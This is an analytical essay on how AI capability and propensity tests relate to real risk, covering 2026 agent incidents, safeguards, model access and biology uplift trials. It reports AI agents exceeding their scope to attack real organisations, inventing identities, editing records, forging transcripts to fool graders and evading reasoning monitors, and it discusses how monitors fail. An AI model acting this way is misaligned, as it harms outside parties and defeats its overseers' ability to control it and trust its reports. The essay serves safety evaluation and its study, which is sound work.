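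The investigation provides limited evidence about the agents' motives. The investigators relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts, and they noticed that it tended to adopt the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The seven questions they agreed on with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances or how training had produced the behaviour. Agents also received assignments from one another, and may have treated these as legitimate instructions. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own analysis and concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do.

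### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident in its own tests while comparing seven models on two simulated networks. Each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. AISI did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone.

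In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Seventeen came from Claude Mythos 5 and the other two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several identities to persuade a maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

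Mistakes in some of the prompts led the agent to conclude that it could only solve the challenge by going beyond its intended scope. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because the agent also acted this way in some runs where it had everything it needed for the intended solution. AISI also can't say when the agent recognised that it was dealing with real people. Willison (2026), a software developer who read the technical report, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. AISI was more surprised, because it had not seen autonomy and deception combine this clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

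### Anthropic's second reading of its own incidents

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 runs. In each case Anthropic had asked the model to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. It told the model that there was no internet access and set no limits on where to look. The machines were in fact online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that had built the tests. The models ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its products, but with their usual safety training.

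The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target, and it continued after acknowledging in its reasoning that the company was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model stopped when it worked out that it had broken into an unconnected company.

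Anthropic first described these events as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, because the models' reasoning kept referring to a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of this account, reported a fourth incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and concluded that its models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. It also admitted that it should not have relied only on what the models wrote to make strong claims about what they believed.

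The company reached this view partly by editing the evidence the models saw and rerunning them from points within the original transcripts. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 proceeded much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop was partly luck.

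These reruns provide better evidence of a tendency than the incidents alone, because they show what the behaviour depends on. They also complicate the findings on evaluation awareness. In the blackmail and scheming studies, models behaved better when their reasoning identified the situation as a test. In Anthropic's incidents, a model that described its surroundings as simulated used this as a reason to continue. This is probably because a simulated blackmail scenario implies that someone may be checking for bad behaviour, while a simulated hacking exercise implies that nobody will get hurt. Testers therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that real behaviour will be worse than test behaviour.

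### Which runs to count

The reports give enough detail to calculate several rates from the same events. OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents it launched, so the first row assumes 30,000 for illustration.

| Runs counted | Runs with the harmful act | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: all agents launched (assumed 30,000) | about 700 | about 2% |
| Hugging Face: the 1,200 agents on the message board | about 700 | about 58% |
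| Hugging Face: the 533 agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack | over 90% of them | over 90% |
| AISI: all 122 runs | 10 | 8.2% |
| AISI: 43 runs of Mythos 5 | 9 | 20.9% |
| AISI: 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 2.9% |
| AISI: 44 runs of the five other models | 0 | 0% |
| Anthropic: 141,006 runs in the July review | 6 | 0.004% |
| Anthropic: 481 million transcripts in the later search | 7 | 0.0000015% |

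The overall rate combines two quantities:

overall rate = share of runs with an opportunity × rate of harmful acts when there is an opportunity

An operator who plans to repeat an exercise unchanged can use the overall rate to predict the number of incidents. But someone who wants to know how a model tends to behave needs the rate among runs where it had the chance to attack an outsider, because a run in a sealed environment can't show whether it would have done so. Many of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts had nothing to do with hacking, and the vast majority gave the model no chance to do anything comparable to the incidents, so the tiny overall rate is not evidence of good behaviour.

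The smallest group in the table gives a rate of over 90% for Hugging Face, which overstates how often agents attack when they have the opportunity. The 533 agents in this group had already found the message board and stayed on it for hours, mostly because they were trying to cheat. The group excludes agents that solved their task honestly or gave up. If 35% of the 30,000 agents had impossible tasks, and all of the attackers were among these 10,500, then about 7% of the agents with impossible tasks joined the attack. This is a better estimate of how the models respond to an impossible task, though it assumes that every agent had an equal chance of finding the board.

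The small number of runs limits what the AISI figures can show. The five models with no unsanctioned actions had 44 runs between them, or about nine each if the institute divided them evenly. A model that misbehaved in 28% of runs would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of behaving well in all nine. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The nine runs with Mythos 5 may therefore be weaker evidence than nine separate decisions would be.

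Researchers can avoid some of these problems by recreating the situation and giving every run the same opportunity. Anthropic did this with the scenario in which Mythos 5 had published its package. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet. Anthropic chose this scenario because Mythos 5 had already failed in it, so the 80% is probably higher than the model's rate across hacking exercises in general.

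A model's rate of completed attacks also depends on its skill. Suppose two models each attempt an attack outside their task in 30% of runs. If the stronger one nearly always succeeds and the weaker one succeeds a fifth of the time, they complete attacks in almost 30% and 6% of runs, although both are equally inclined to go out of bounds. The higher rate is still alarming, because an operator has to deal with completed attacks. This problem affects AISI's figures less, because its 19 actions include failed attempts.

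### Faulty tests and real tendencies

Testers made mistakes in all three sets of incidents, and some observers think these mistakes explain most of what happened. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's four cases as a problem in the evaluation supply chain, since one partner had built all the tests. According to a commentary in SC Media, that partner, Irregular, traced the incidents its customers had publicly disclosed to a single underlying issue. The commentary also warns against treating the incidents as the same, because Anthropic's models went through a connection that someone had left open, whereas OpenAI's models broke out of an environment that its designers had tried to seal.

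The difference affects what each case shows about propensity. Anthropic told its models to attack something and that everything was simulated, and it did not list which systems were off limits. A human contractor with the same briefing might also have attacked a real company, at least at first. OpenAI explicitly told its agents to use only one flaw, but they broke through a barrier to get out and acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of scope. Their behavior is much stronger evidence of a tendency to break rules when a task is otherwise impossible. AISI's case is somewhere in between. Its agents had permission to use the internet and no instruction against deceiving people, but they could hardly have thought that inventing a reviewer to get malicious code accepted was part of the exercise.

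Comparing models also helps separate the two explanations. If a faulty environment were the whole cause, different models in the same environment should misbehave at similar rates. In AISI's runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions about seven times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, and in Anthropic's rebuilt scenario it did so more than twice as often as its successors. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. These differences suggest that the behavior comes partly from the models and that training can change it. AISI's comparison is less precise because the misconfigured prompts may not have been spread evenly across the models.

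The faults still matter for estimating risk, because they determine how often such a tendency leads to harm. Ordinary users rarely give a model an impossible hacking task, a budget that lasts for days and a network full of copies of itself. The missing filters matter too. OpenAI maintains that its product guardrails would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, and Anthropic's tests suggest that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. These are the developers' own assessments, made after they knew what to look for. But customers also set impossible tasks, such as asking for software that can't meet its specification or records that don't exist, and an agent with broad permissions could get around an obstacle in much the same way.

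### Whether the system has to mean it

An essay in Breakthrough Journal argues that there is little evidence, in the Hugging Face case or others, of AI agents acting of their own volition. According to the essay, the agents learned their tactics in training, where undetected cheating earned rewards, and OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and huge computing budgets in a poorly secured environment with the safeguards off. The essay adds that every high-profile incident happened in a setting designed to test a model's limits, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

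Much of this agrees with what investigators found. METR did not report that agents pursued goals unrelated to their tasks, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its incidents. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack to its research environment more than two months earlier, which fits an explanation based on learned habits. The essay's claim about safeguards is also correct as far as the public record goes, but it shouldn't reassure anyone about the models themselves, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already publicly available and took part in the attack once its filters were off.

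The essay states that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous, much less self-aware, and it does not conclude that the agents are safe. Hugging Face had to contain the same intrusion whether or not the agents wanted anything. Propensity here means the rate at which a system does something in a given kind of situation. A risk estimate needs that rate, the number of such situations and the severity of the result, and none of them requires settling what the system wanted.

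Whether an agent has volition, or something that functions like it, would change how we should expect it to behave. If it has only learned a habit of going around obstacles, it should misbehave mainly where it meets one, and developers can reduce the harm by fixing broken tasks and no longer rewarding cheating. If it has a stable goal of its own, it could look for opportunities in situations nobody had thought to test, and might behave well until it found one. One of the METR investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot that may be the last. The evidence so far does not require the more worrying explanation, that the agents had a stable goal of their own, but the investigations did not test for it. The questions METR and OpenAI agreed on did not include whether the agents would have been willing to do more severe harm.

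Signs of concealment are probably the most relevant evidence here, but they are mixed. The OpenAI agents worked hard to falsify their transcripts, and at least 96 transcripts contain successful small-scale forgeries, but nearly all the reasoning behind them was about the automated grader. METR found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people. AISI's agent tried to mislead people who were examining its code. Anthropic reports no attempts to conceal evidence, but its new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The reasoning described the environment as a simulation and the monitor treated that description as true, so this kind of monitor can fail even if the model never tries to deceive it.

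## Safeguards and access

The third premise in the argument from a test score to a risk is that someone can access the capability. Even if a model can write a working attack on a web browser, someone who wants one still needs an account, a model that complies and filters that miss the answer, and must finish before the company notices and closes the account. Capability tests don't measure these barriers, and testers usually remove some of them before they start.

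### Necessary and sufficient

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) use dangerous capability evaluations to find out whether a model needs safeguards against misuse, and red teaming to find out whether those safeguards are good enough. In red teaming, people or AI systems try to misuse the protected system without causing real harm, and see how far they get.

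The developer starts with a threat model, writes tasks that stand in for the ability an attacker would need, and sets a threshold score. If the model scores below the threshold, the developer argues that misuse is implausible because the model lacks the ability, and adds no safeguards. If the model scores above it, the developer adds safeguards, has a red team attack them, and strengthens them when the red team gets through.

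A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. An "inability" case relies on capability tests, and a "red-teamed" case relies on failed attacks. A low capability score can therefore support a claim of safety almost by itself, provided the testers tried hard enough to elicit the capability. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger. It rules out the inability case, so the developer must then show that the safeguards work.

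It is hard to show that safeguards will stop outsiders from misusing a system. Shah and colleagues call it naive to assume that nobody can misuse it just because the company's own testers can't, since a real attacker may put in much more effort. If 20 testers spend 100 hours each and 50,000 members of the public spend one hour each, the public has spent 25 times as many hours as the testers. To compensate, Shah and colleagues propose giving the red team advantages that outsiders lack, such as full knowledge of the defences or a filter with looser settings. They also want the red team to be separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots.

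According to Shah and colleagues, red teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but relating that difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

### Why testers remove refusals

A test of whether a model needs safeguards has to exclude them, because otherwise a low score caused by refusals could persuade the developer that the model needs none. Testers therefore switch off the filters around the model and either discount the questions it refuses or use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with requests the ordinary version would refuse.

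OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, has examples of both methods. On 156 questions about errors in laboratory procedures, Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for refusals. Both scores exceeded OpenAI's threshold of 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts, so the adjustment did not change the result.

In two harder biology tests, the model had to predict the results of unpublished experiments. On one, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary version 0.42, against a threshold of 0.75. On the other, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60. Refusals evidently did not cause the low scores. An inability case needs this kind of result because it suggests the model would still score low even if every safeguard failed.

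A high score from such a test describes a system that most users never use. Chatbot subscribers can't select the helpful-only version or switch off the filters, so for them the score is roughly an upper limit on the help they can get. It is a much closer estimate of the help available to an employee who works with the unprotected version, or to a thief who has stolen it.

### Four kinds of access

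One model can reach people in four main ways, and the safeguards differ in each.

| Who uses the model | Safeguards that usually apply | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Isolation, monitoring, limits on who can open the model's files | The developer can switch off any of them, including refusals |
| Vetted partners | Checks on who may join, monitoring, narrower refusals and filters | The developer can relax them for a partner; the partner cannot |
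| The public, through a filtered service | Refusals, filters, monitoring, account closure | Only the developer, though some users may get past them |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | Refusals learned in training | Anyone with the skill to retrain the model |

OpenAI's internal safeguards for Astra include encrypting saved copies of the model and monitoring every run in which it uses tools, with alerts to staff who can stop the run. New versions must also pass alignment tests before staff can use them widely. These controls matter because employees may have access to a stronger model than anyone outside the company. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's review of Anthropic's latest safety report, notes that a recent METR estimate of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic referred to an internal model, not the one the company had released.

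Vetting replaces some technical barriers with a judgement about people. Anthropic again used one model with two sets of safeguards for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. In November 2026, OpenAI instead trained a separate model for security work. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a system that finds exploitable flaws and is meant to stay within the limits researchers set. Security teams apply for access through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders. If vetting works, the remaining danger comes from a dishonest member of an approved team, a stolen login or a model that exceeds its instructions.

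A filtered public service has far more users, and the developer knows little about most of them. But the developer keeps control of the model. It can watch for suspicious patterns, and if it discovers a weakness, it can tighten a filter or withdraw the model within days. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that it considers higher risk.

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, gives up that control. A company that hosts the model can add its own filters, but someone running it on private machines can leave them out, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Removing the dangerous ability from the model altogether would, in principle, protect even downloaded copies. Shah and colleagues report that this has remained technically elusive and may damage useful abilities too much to be practical. For a downloadable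 model, then, the score without refusals is close to what a skilled attacker would get.

### Marginal risk and open models

Developers who publish weights often defend a release by its low marginal risk, as Meta did with its Code World Model. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this argument into a method with six steps in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*:

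1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Gather evidence of the extra risk that open models bring.
5. Assess how easily defences could adapt to that extra risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The method can give opposite answers for different harms. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to software flaws, they judged the extra risk low at the time, partly because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the same models. For fake intimate images of real people, they judged it considerable, because open models made the images much easier to produce and good defences were hard to find. They reviewed earlier studies of misuse, including for bioweapons and cyberattacks, and found that most had skipped some of the method's steps. For example, a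 study might show that a model gives out dangerous information but not check whether a web search would produce the same information.

The framework is a useful correction to arguments that rely only on a capability score. Its main weakness is that the baseline rises with each release, as it did for Beam. If each new model raises the chance of a successful attack by 2% compared with the model before it, the chance is about 2.7 times as high after 50 releases. Two developers can also justify their releases by pointing to each other's.

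One remedy is to report how a model compares with both a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year, and current rivals. Anthropic's 2026 safety policy goes some way towards this. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic is supposed to be candid about the overall danger in its regular risk reports, even when a model adds little to what competitors already offer.

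Marginal risk is still the better measure for some decisions. When a company withholds a model, its rivals' models stay online, so it makes sense for the company to ask what its own release would change. A government that can set rules for every developer has more reason to consider total risk. In either case, the comparison should use tools that the attacker could obtain. A downloadable model that scores no higher than a filtered commercial one might still help someone a great deal if the commercial filters would have stopped them.

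### GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety policy. Earlier models had reached only High, the level below. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

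OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model meets the threshold "with the right tools and access". Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of the flaws from its training. The company then built a test from 20 more recently published flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

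This is strong evidence of capability, but the phrase about tools and access limits what can be concluded from it. OpenAI notes that the model produced the results on the newer flaws with the permissions of Daybreak Blue, a tier of its programme for defenders, rather than with ordinary customer settings. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company planned to give the advanced abilities first to a small group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue. At launch, the model helped with defensive tasks such as security code review, while OpenAI blocked exploit creation, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

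The restriction leaves several routes to harm. A member of the test group could misuse the model, or lose control of an account. A member of the public could get past the refusals and filters. Astra could also do damage without a malicious user. OpenAI treats this as a separate route to severe harm, both during internal development and after release.

The main published figure on misuse is that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get round its cybersecurity restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is probably real, but its size is hard to interpret. According to the system card, attacker models wrote the prompts in the fixed test set to defeat earlier GPT models, so a newer model has an advantage. OpenAI took half of those prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not simply learned to recognise its training examples.

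These tests also ran the model without the product's filters, so the full system should do better. How much better depends on whether the filters catch the harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. Suppose the model lets through 85 of 1,000 harmful requests and the filters catch 90% of all harmful requests. Then 8 or 9 requests get through if the two safeguards fail independently, but as many as 85 could if both tend to fail on the same difficult requests.

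The evidence about unprompted harm comes from simulations. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in and gave the models tempting ways to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had rejected one of its actions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol.

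OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The published results do not establish this, because most of them compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can be much safer than its predecessor and still not be safe enough, particularly if it is also better at hacking. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in every setting.

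One safeguard also became weaker. OpenAI monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of unauthorised behaviour, but its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra has more control over that reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade the internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI has mostly seen this evasion under instruction, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks rules less often, but the monitors are there in case those tests are wrong.

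### Stronger models on general sale

Restricted release kept this level of ability within a small group only briefly. On 17 November 2026, less than two weeks after introducing GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, to its paying customers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* concluded that anyone, including people probing a bank's customer portal, could now use a model that can find and exploit flaws, and that banks must assume attackers have the same tools as defenders.

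A more capable model can give ordinary customers less help with hacking if its safeguards are stricter. Both GPT-6.2 models are at the Critical level, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). In an internal test on recent browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra got its own code to run in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded by tightening the default limits on requests for riskier help. As a result, the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

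Safeguards matter more in a mass-market product, however, because a failure of the filters exposes the capability to everyone rather than to a small group of testers the company has vetted. OpenAI had improved the capability in the GPT-6.2 models, but Infobae also reports that in early tests they were less resistant than GPT-6 Astra to attempts to bypass their rules, after which OpenAI adjusted the refusals.

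A bank planning its defences could reasonably adopt the assumption PYMNTS recommends, because preparing for a competent attacker costs much less than being caught unprepared by one. The assumption is not an estimate of how many attackers have the capability.

### What refusal rates leave out

Refusal rates appear in most public comparisons of AI safety because they are easy to compute. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than its capabilities. It also says that calling a model safer than its predecessor means only that it did better on a set of tests that people designed.

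Refusing requests does not always protect people. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes Anthropic's example of conversations about suicide. A model that turned away every such user would do well on a test that counts refusals but would fail people in a crisis. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests and withhold the operational details that would enable harm, so "an appropriate response is rarely a flat refusal". It recommends measuring both how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. The index in Artificial Analysis's *Toward a safer future* (2026), which ranks models on public tests and one adversarial test, combines these two measures.

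Single-question tests also imitate real use poorly, because a model that responds well to the first message may respond badly by the fifth. According to Business Standard, Anthropic addresses this by having another AI model play the user and react to each answer. The model under test fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. Grading can also go wrong, because an AI judge may rate an answer as safe if it contains a warning, even when harmful information follows.

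If a model refuses 91.5% of harmful requests, and its response to each is independent of the others, a person who makes ten requests has a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. OpenAI's test with attackers that adapt over several messages accounts for this by counting the model as successful only if it resists every attempt within a given budget. This stricter standard better reflects protection against a determined attacker.

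A refusal rate also gives every question the same weight. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and an attacker needs help with only one difficult step because the answers to the other 99 are in any library. A model that refuses those 99 and explains the difficult step has a refusal rate of 99%, but it has given the attacker all the help that mattered. A model that refuses only the difficult step has a refusal rate of 1%. Which refusals matter depends on the threat model, so a refusal rate calculated without one can rank the less safe model higher.

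### Inside the company

The public and vetted versions of a model are usually the best protected. At a briefing in September 2026, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, drew attention to the versions inside the companies. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Chan as telling reporters that these models often haven't had much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan also suggested that the tests companies publish before a release may not represent the conditions in which they have used the model.

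Chan did not connect his remarks to a specific incident, and a briefing is weaker evidence than an inspection. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that the models behind their break-ins ran without the usual protections. To measure a capability fully, a company has to build and run a version of the model with fewer protections, often before it knows what the model can do. During that time, the capability score applies to a system running on the company's own machines.

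OpenAI and Anthropic have both since changed their practice. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the work case by case before restoring it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI later paused training its most capable systems and cut off their internet access before resuming. Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access and introduced real-time monitoring for web-search tests that still needed it. These measures directly address the known failures, though most of what outsiders know about the measures comes from the companies.

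Someone who stole the weights of a vetted-access model could run it without filters, monitoring or account checks, and a stolen helpful-only version would not need retraining to remove refusals. Shah and colleagues recommend limiting the number of people who can access the weights on their own, by having staff work through controlled interfaces. Anthropic's policy requires protection against insiders and recommends that the industry protect against chief executives too. The policy refers to the fourth of the five security levels that RAND has proposed for protecting model weights.

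A red team that attacks a chatbot through its public interface learns nothing about whether an employee could steal the model. A safety case for a system like Astra therefore needs a separate argument about the company's own security. That argument becomes more urgent as capability scores rise, because a more capable model is more worth stealing.

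## When capability tests overstate the risk

The fourth premise in the argument from a test score to a risk is that the capability adds to what people could do without it and works in real conditions. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon or break into a working hospital, so they use a safe test that resembles part of the job. When the test is easier than the real job, a high score makes the danger look greater than it is.

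### What a virology score measures

In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), the biochemist Steph Batalis suggests reading AI safety tests the way her graduate-school journal club read papers, by asking what the experimenters measured and which claims the measurement supported. She gives the example of the capital of Laos, which many people can't name unprompted but can pick out of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Either question gives some information about a person's knowledge of geography, but a correct answer is weaker evidence when the options are listed.

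The Virology Capabilities Test also provides the answer options. In the version Meta used, experts scored 22.0% and gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7%. On a similar test about dangerous human pathogens, the scores were 31.0% and 48.1%. The latest models score 55% to 61% on the virology test, according to *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times, May 2026). These results show that models are better than experts at judging statements about a failed experiment when somebody has already described the failure in technical language and listed the possible explanations. A beginner whose cells have died has to notice what matters, describe it and think of explanations to check.

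The test is still hard to pass by luck. A question with five statements has 32 combinations of true and false, so a guesser would get about 3% of such questions right. But an answer counts only if every statement is right, which widens the gap between models and experts. If a question has six statements and a test-taker judges each one independently, the experts' 22.0% corresponds to getting 78% of individual statements right, and gpt-oss-120b's 40.7% corresponds to 86%. On that assumption, the model gets more statements right than the experts do, but far fewer than twice as many.

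Some other tests have a weaker connection to misuse. In one common design, the testers add errors to published laboratory protocols and ask the model to find them. Batalis points out that finding these errors is not direct evidence that a model can help someone troubleshoot a failed experiment. Epoch AI adds that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

The scores also don't measure how well people can use the models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), biology novices who took the virology test with help from models scored 28%, about half of what the latest models score by themselves, though the novices had older models. The study still found a large benefit overall. Across eight sets of in silico tasks, meaning tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only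 the internet, and they outperformed experts. The test scores would be a fair warning if risk depended only on this kind of work.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether the advantage carries over to physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial, which involved 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to learn to measure small volumes of liquid, grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a virus used in research and measure genetic material.

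All 153 participants had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. Of these, 77 were randomly given access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the safety filters that might have blocked some requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

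The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people with models did (5.2%), compared with five people with only the internet (6.6%).

The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to distinguish a useless tool from a fairly helpful one. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

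Expert forecasters predicted that 27% of the group with models, about 21 people, would complete the central tasks. The results do rule that out, because if it had been the true rate, the chance of four or fewer succeeding would have been about one in a million. The forecasters also expected 12% of the internet group to succeed, so they were predicting that models would multiply the success rate by 2.25, and that ratio is still inside the confidence interval. Their main error was to overestimate how many beginners could do the work, with or without models.

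Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of beginners could do a task with the internet alone, about 28% could do it with AI, but the true figure might be anywhere from 15% to 52%. This estimate deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers added the analysis in response to the low completion rates. But it fits the more detailed results. The group with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, grew cells successfully more often (68.8% compared with 55.3%), and did so about six days sooner.

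All of this describes models from mid-2025. According to METR (2026), where one of the trial's authors works, four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. METR reports that the result surprised most specialists and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. But it warns that many participants may have been slow to learn to use the models well, and that outside developers may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

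### Paper exercises and bench work

Earlier and smaller trials had similar results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares them (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

| What people did | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team exercise, with models and the web or the web alone (2024) | 15 teams | No significant benefit from models |
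| Laboratory work in an Anthropic trial (2025) | 8 people | No evidence of a benefit |
| Laboratory work in a pilot trial (2025) | 10 people | Trend in favour of AI, with too few people to be sure |
| Biology on a computer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) | 57 novices | 4.16 times the accuracy |
| Laboratory work, Hong and colleagues (2026) | 153 novices | No significant difference |

The same comparison lists a trial, described by Epoch AI as text-based, in which Claude Opus 4 raised performance by a factor of 2.53 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 raised it by a factor of 1.70. Large measured benefits have come from work on a screen, while laboratory studies have found small or uncertain ones. But the laboratory studies had few participants or few successes, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

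*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, adds that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A trial that recruits only novices could therefore underestimate how much AI would help a biology graduate.

In a more recent trial, Reflection AI compared how well Beam and Kimi K3, another open model, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus. Graders checked each plan for 14 elements needed to succeed in a laboratory. The difference between the models was not statistically significant, the group was small, and nobody carried out the plans. This comparison can help in judging whether Beam adds to the danger from existing open models, but it can't show whether either model would enable a novice to complete the laboratory work. Reflection AI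 says its laboratory trials for more capable models are still in their early stages.

### Why good scores did not become finished work

Part of the explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, who co-authored the Active Site trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts to see how much this mattered in the DNA assembly task. Participants in that task had to choose the right pieces from a collection before starting any bench work.

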